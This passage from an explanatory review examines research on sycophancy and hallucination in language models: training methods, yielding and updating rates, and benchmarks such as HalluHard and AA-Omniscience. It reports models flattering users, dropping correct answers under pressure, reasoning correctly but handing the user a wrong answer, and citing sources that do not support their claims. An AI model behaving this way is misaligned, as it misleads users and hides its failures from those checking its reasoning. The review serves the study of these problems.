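| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points. Irpan and colleagues conclude that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well, but on Gemini only training the model to match words produced a gain larger than chance would easily produce. Both methods kept accuracy on unmodified questions within 2.5 points of its original level. The two methods seem to change the model in different ways, since training Gemma 3 4B to match words moved its activations for the modified and unmodified prompts further apart.

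The target answers need to come from the current model. Training Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent and made it follow users' wrong suggestions more often.

Consistency training also made the models better at refusing harmful requests in disguise, although some of them then refused more harmless requests too.

The scores for avoiding wrong suggestions have two weaknesses. They penalise a model for choosing the suggested wrong answer even when it would have chosen that answer anyway, which Chua and colleagues' measure does not do. The suggestions were also wrong in both training and testing, so a model could do well by learning to reject whatever the user proposes. Chua and colleagues randomised their suggestions to avoid teaching this.

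### Keeping an unsupported answer

The method trains the model to repeat its own first answer, which nobody has checked. If that answer had been that Canty was a poet, the model would have learned to keep giving it however the user phrased the question. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model behaves well on clean prompts. A version of GPT-3.5 unaffected by any hint in Chua and colleagues' tests would still have answered more than a third of the questions wrongly.

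Random suggestions also teach the model to reject some corrections. If a model answers 63 per cent of four-option questions correctly, then in about 9 per cent of the training examples ($0.37 \times 0.25$) its own answer is wrong and the user suggests the right one. A developer could keep only the clean answers that pass a check against evidence, but part of the method's appeal is that it needs no judge of what is true.

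A chatbot should change even a supported answer when it is given better evidence. Neither experiment tested whether chatbots do this, because nothing added to the prompts was a good reason to change an answer.

### Separating justified from unjustified changes

Many tests of sycophancy count changed answers without separating corrected mistakes from abandoned right answers. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for this. SycEval's overall rate includes any switch between a right and a wrong answer after a challenge, even a valid one, although SycEval also reports the two directions separately.

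Ma and colleagues measure the two kinds of change on different questions. Let $N_c$ be the number of questions that the model first answers correctly, and $Y$ the number of those that it gets wrong after the user writes "I think the answer is", names a wrong answer, and asks whether the model is sure. Let $N_w$ be the number that it first answers wrongly, and $U$ the number of those that it corrects after receiving a note with relevant evidence. Then

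$$\text{yielding} = \frac{Y}{N_c}, \qquad \text{updating} = \frac{U}{N_w}.$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at first and abandons 24 of those answers under pressure, its yielding rate is 40 per cent. If it corrects 30 of its 40 wrong answers when it sees evidence, its updating rate is 75 per cent. A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate.

The tests covered four open models and four sets of questions. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to user pressure 70.5 per cent of the time on average and updated its answer when given evidence 60.7 per cent of the time. Qwen3-8B yielded 17.1 per cent of the time and updated 53.7 per cent of the time. All four models updated less often when the same evidence followed the words "I think", as if it were the user's opinion.

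Next, they used DPO to train the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. These are the changes for Llama 3.1, in percentage points:

| Questions | Resist pressure: yielding | Resist pressure: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, popular misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA, short factual questions | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
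| EX-FEVER, claims to verify | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA, mathematics problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training Llama only to resist pressure made it much less willing to accept evidence on EX-FEVER and AQuA but slightly more willing on PopQA, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence worked better, though it yielded to pressure more often on AQuA. Across the four models, this combined training failed to improve both behaviours together in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3 was the hardest to improve, and training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four sets of questions.

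Ma and colleagues did not test consistency training, but *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) has a similar conclusion in its title: models learn to follow cues less but not to tell which ones deserve attention.

### Whether models are trying to please

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer responses that agree with them, so preference training rewards agreement. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation overemphasizes the user's approval. They think models treat any statement in the prompt as evidence and give a user's unsupported statement too much weight.

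They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and they varied its source. An unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but it had much more effect when it came from an expert, a reference work or a search tool than from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference, which suggests they weren't agreeing merely to win the user's approval.

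This account helps explain why training against sycophancy can also block corrections. In a further test, half of the claims were true and corrected a mistake the model had made. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the claim came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also usually kept its answer, whoever made the claim. System prompts that warned against deferring to the user reduced both kinds of change.

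The 98 per cent rate does not show good judgement either, because the prompt only described the source as reliable and half of the claims were false. Under attribution standards, a textbook supports a claim only if its text does, so a model with access to the source should read it before changing its answer.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no supporting argument made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found a similar imbalance when the pressure came from other models. Unanimous wrong answers did much more harm than unanimous right answers did good, and asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably solve the problem.

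Checking a model's reasoning can miss that the model gave in to user pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models under eight turns of pressure. When the strongest reasoners failed, they most often still reasoned to the right option but gave the user the wrong one.

### Whether newer models yield less

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46 per cent of answers on average across ten models. There is good evidence that this weakness has faded. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (November 2026), Queen and Zou of Stanford University repeated the tests behind 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class a finding as expired when the trend across models leaves a fifth or less of the original effect, and the finding that models abandon correct answers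 when challenged meets that definition.

In the same study, another form of sycophancy became stronger, in which a model adjusts its praise to match the user's preference. For example, it might praise a poem more because the user likes it. So newer models may abandon fewer correct answers but flatter users more.

A report by UNESCO and University College London, also from November 2026, found much worse results on factual questions. Models correctly answered 90 per cent of neutral questions about climate science, according to *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026). But *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points across 15 models.

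Harder tests may explain part of the disagreement. The UNESCO researchers disagreed with the models, pretended to be experts and argued from made-up evidence. A chatbot that cannot look anything up has no sure way to recognise invented evidence. But Illingworth (2026) notes in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* that the models abandoned most of the lost answers at the first objection, so harder tests cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of models could also matter. The UNESCO report names only two of the 15 and gives no separate results for them, so readers cannot tell whether older or weaker models account for the fall.

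The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since Queen and Zou point out that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models. The gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 shows how much two recent models from one company can differ. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models yielded less than smaller ones from the same family.

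*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on personal decisions. All of them gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. The paper found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

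## How often chatbots still make unsupported statements, 2025–2026

Most of the experiments so far compared a model before and after one change in its training. A commercial chatbot is the combined result of many such changes, plus whatever search tools and instructions the developer has added. In tests from 2025 and 2026, such systems had hallucination rates from about 1 per cent to more than 95 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in how hard the questions were and which denominator the testers used to calculate the rate.

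Several older tests had become too easy to separate the best models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that GPT-5 gets 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA right when it reasons before answering and searches the web, and that about 3 per cent of the test's questions are faulty. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented subjects, the GPT-5 family's error rate had fallen to around 1 per cent even without a browser. Fan and colleagues wanted questions that stay hard even when a model can search the web, and conversations instead of single prompts.

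### Three turns, with citations required

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions are about papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half are about papers with more than 1,000. After the chatbot answers, another language model plays the user, reading the conversation and asking a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

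The checking works claim by claim. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation, and the system takes five from each response. For each one it runs up to five rounds of searches, opens the most promising pages and PDFs, and selects about 1,500 words that bear on the claim. GPT-5-mini then decides whether the cited source exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports what the chatbot wrote. A claim that fails on either count is a hallucination:

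$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{claims that have a citation and can be checked}}.$$

The HalluHard project's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives an example in which a user asks for a simple way to test hallucination and the chatbot recommends SimpleQA. The chatbot cites the right paper but adds that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, so the response passes the check on its reference but fails the check on its content.

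Answers to programming questions seldom cite anything, so GPT-5-mini reads the whole response and searches the web. It flags the response if the code installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something missing from a package, or calls an invented function. The rate for these questions is therefore the share of responses flagged, rather than the share of claims.

Under the instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if any detail is wrong, so a true statement of law cited with the wrong year counts as a hallucination. A description also fails if the source supports only part of it. But a claim without a citation is not counted, so a chatbot could lower its hallucination rate by giving citations only for the claims it is surest of.

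To test the automatic judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0 per cent of references and 87.9 per cent of content. The students agreed with each other on 93.5 per cent of references and 92.5 per cent of content. SAFE, an earlier checker that reads only the snippets on a search-results page, matched the agreed labels on 81.8 per cent of content. The sample is small and comes from one subject, and the agreement figures don't show whether the judge tends to be too harsh or too lenient. Differences of a few percentage points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

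These are some of the hallucination rates, averaged over the three turns:

| Model | Average | Medical | Research | Legal | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% |
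| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76.8% | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 74.6% |

The average combines three shares of claims with one share of responses, so it is useful for ranking models but has no simple meaning.

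Web search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent. Most of the drop came from research and medical questions, where the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points. With search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2, but the benefit did not grow steadily with more reasoning. On legal questions, its rate of unsupported statements was 46.4 per cent with no reasoning, 28.8 with a little, 33.5 with a medium amount and 25.7 with a lot. DeepSeek's model did no better with reasoning than without. Fan and colleagues note that models which reason more tend to write longer answers with more citations, which gives them more chances to make errors.

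All of these models date from the second half of 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs. Newer and larger models did better on HalluHard (GPT-5.2's average error rate was 13 points lower than GPT-5's), so the current ones probably do better than those tested. The pattern of errors will probably change more slowly than the rates.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

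Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, web search reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that were wrong or non-existent from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent. The share of its claims that went beyond their source fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent.

The two failures overlap, because a claim with an invented reference nearly always fails on content as well. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly described source which doesn't support them:

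| Model, research questions | Reference wrong or non-existent | Real source, claim unsupported | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search got rid of most of the bad references for both models, but the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misrepresented a real source fell only from 47.2 to 46.2 per cent. This error is worse for users than a bad reference because the link opens and the title looks right, so only someone who reads the paper will notice it.

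Fan and colleagues offer two reasons. Paper titles appear all over the web, but a study's details usually appear only in its full text, so a model is more likely to have learned the title than the findings. Many papers are also available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

Claude's advantage may be partly due to the kinds of sources it cited rather than greater faithfulness. It cited far more encyclopedia pages than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easy to open and summarise correctly, though a researcher might still prefer the original paper as a source.

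A rate of 30 per cent may still be progress since the 2023 audit of four search engines, in which about a quarter of citations failed to support their statements. The questions in that audit were far easier, and it gave some credit for partial support.

### Why later turns get worse

On legal, research and medical questions, hallucination rates rose from the first turn of a conversation to the third. This matters because developers who used source-checked rewards in 2025 and 2026 trained and tested their models mostly on single responses.

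Fan and colleagues argue that a model builds on its own mistakes because it rereads the whole conversation before each reply. As evidence, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first turn came up again later. On research questions, the share across seven models ranged from 4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 (10 of 256) to 20 per cent for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166).

Ten repeated references can't explain much of a general rise. A model might build on an earlier error without citing the same source again, and this count would miss it. Another explanation is that the follow-up questions are harder. The language model playing the user has instructions to be specific, so a conversation that opens with a general rule of evidence may move on to a particular precedent that the chatbot has less information about. Fan and colleagues did not separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by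 correcting the errors in the first answer by hand, asking the same follow-up, and checking whether the second answer improves.

In programming, errors became less common as the conversation went on. These conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which gives the chatbot less to invent. The scoring may also contribute, because a single invented function fails the whole response, so later responses would fail less often if they contain less code.

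So the number of turns probably matters less than what the later turns ask for. Narrowing the task to code already on the screen makes a correct answer easier, but asking for finer detail from memory makes it harder.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions to see when models guess and when they admit ignorance. Some questions were about real but obscure things, such as the dimensions of Abir Karmakar's painting *Surface 6*. Others were about things that don't exist, such as an artwork titled *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*.

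Models abstained more often on the invented items than on the obscure ones, where they were more likely to guess. The suggested reason is that invented titles don't appear in the training text, while obscure ones appear just enough to prompt a guess. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often when it could reason first, especially on obscure items. DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend.

This weakens some of the evidence for training models to abstain. For example, R-Tuning's best results came partly from questions about invented concepts. If models recognise invented concepts comparatively easily, those results are weak evidence of how they would handle a user's question about an obscure court case or a minor drug interaction.

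### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether models' answers from memory are true, whereas HalluHard measures whether cited sources support a claim. The models have no search tool or supplied text, and their answers are checked against an answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) used an automated agent to write questions from reliable sources, and people reviewed them. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the test began with 6,000 questions in 42 topics, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

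Let $C$ be the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones, $P$ the number of partly correct ones and $D$ the number of questions the model declines. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, defines

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+D}.$$

The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of its answers are wrong. A separate net score, on a scale from −100 to 100, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

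Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partly correct answers:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 68 |
| B | 40 | 18 | 42 | 18/60 = 30% | 22 |

Model A answers twice as many questions correctly as Model B and gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is twice as high. This is because the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Model A has 20 of these, and it guesses on 12 of them. A user who asks a random question from the set is less likely to get a false answer from A, but on a question that neither model can answer correctly, B is more likely to decline to answer.

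Artificial Analysis published these rates in the autumn of 2026:

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | October and December |
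| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% | December |

OpenAI made a large improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy also rose modestly. The rise from 51 to 59 per cent since then may not mean that performance got worse, because Artificial Analysis changed the test in October to drop questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions.

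GPT-6.2 Astra, whose hallucination rate is 59 per cent, also has the second-highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest. At maximum effort it answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, the best of any model. These figures imply that it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declines to answer about 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 per cent, though rounding could move that by six points either way. So the model with the best net score resembles Model A, and guesses more often than not when it doesn't have the right answer.

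LFM3-1.7B, a model with only about 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, 8 per cent. A model that size can't store many facts, so most of the questions it declines are probably ones that larger models would answer correctly.

In the spring of 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57 per cent, but a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. That rate covers only the 43 per cent of questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 per cent of all questions.

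Artificial Analysis has partly addressed Kalai and colleagues' complaint that the best-known tests reward guessing. Its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models, gives a weight of 10 per cent to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Under those weights, some guessing lowers a model's index score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. It gets 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate of 50 per cent, for a total of 8.5. If it now guesses on ten of the questions it had declined and gets five right, its accuracy points rise to 6.5, but its hallucination rate rises to 25/35, or 71 per cent, which is worth only 1.4 points. The total falls to 7.9, although the model would have moved up in a ranking by accuracy alone.

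Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which can look very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's rate as 4.2 per cent, then changed it to 2 per cent later that day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Variation of that size can't explain the gap between OpenAI's figures and Artificial Analysis' 51 per cent for the same model, but a different set of questions and a different denominator easily could.

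### Answers about news and voting

Neither benchmark uses questions that ordinary people ask chatbots. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. They found serious problems with sourcing, such as a missing or misleading attribution, in 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The 45 per cent figure also covers missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a rate of unsupported statements. The other two figures come closer to separating lack of support from falsehood, and lack of support was more common.

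In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the logistics of voting in the US midterm elections and checked only whether the answers were right. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or out of date. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

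Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied it had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

An error of this kind can keep someone from voting, so the error rate matters more here than on a quiz about obscure paintings. Claude did poorly even though Anthropic leads on AA-Omniscience. A model may be accurate on many settled facts and still give last year's registration deadline.

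### Tests with supplied documents

In HalluHard, the chatbot must find or remember its own sources. In much office use, the user supplies the document, as in the knowledge-grounded dialogue of 2018 to 2022. Recent tests of how well chatbots keep to a supplied document often involve a single task instead of a conversation. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has long ranked models by how often their summaries of a document add something that isn't in it. It replaced its test documents after the leading models' scores had become too close together at the top to distinguish them.

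Artificial Analysis runs a harder legal test with Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Models work through 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. The current version checks every finished document against the task's source documents, and work that meets all the other criteria still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This is close to the all-or-nothing rule that Binary RAR applies in training, except that a small error doesn't reduce the credit to zero.

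MHB, a medical benchmark by Lu, Liu and colleagues, tests models in dialogues of several turns and in the analysis of clinical case reports. It treats hallucination as plausible but factually incorrect information, so it too tests whether statements are true more than whether they are supported. FaithDial is still unusual in judging each turn of a conversation against a passage for that turn.

### Whole products and the effect of training

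The figures in these tables are for whole products. Several parts of a product affect them, so they are not a direct measure of each company's training.

In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5's 8-point lead over GPT-5.2 when both could search could come from the model, the search tool or the choice of sources. Each model used its own company's search tool with default settings, and the two tools led them to different sorts of pages. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned.

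Effort settings also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 11 per cent at high effort in October and 4 per cent at medium effort on the December leaderboard. If the questions were the same, a setting that users can change shifted the rate by more than the gap between many rival models. The leaderboard also lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", so the entry describes a configuration and not just one trained model. The dispute over Claude's voting answers concerned safeguards that may be present in one interface but not another.

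Comparing successive models from one company removes some of these differences, but not enough. The drop from 92 to 51 per cent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is consistent with OpenAI having trained the newer model to abstain. It could also have happened because the newer model is better at judging its own knowledge, as Fan and colleagues suspect of GPT-5.2 when it reasons.

Comparing one model with and without search is much cleaner, so HalluHard's clearest finding is about search. Measuring the effect of training requires a similar comparison, between two copies of one model that differ only in the training being studied and run with the same tools and effort setting. Academic researchers have done this with small open models such as Qwen3-8B. The companies that make the leading chatbots keep intermediate copies of their models and could run the same comparison on those.
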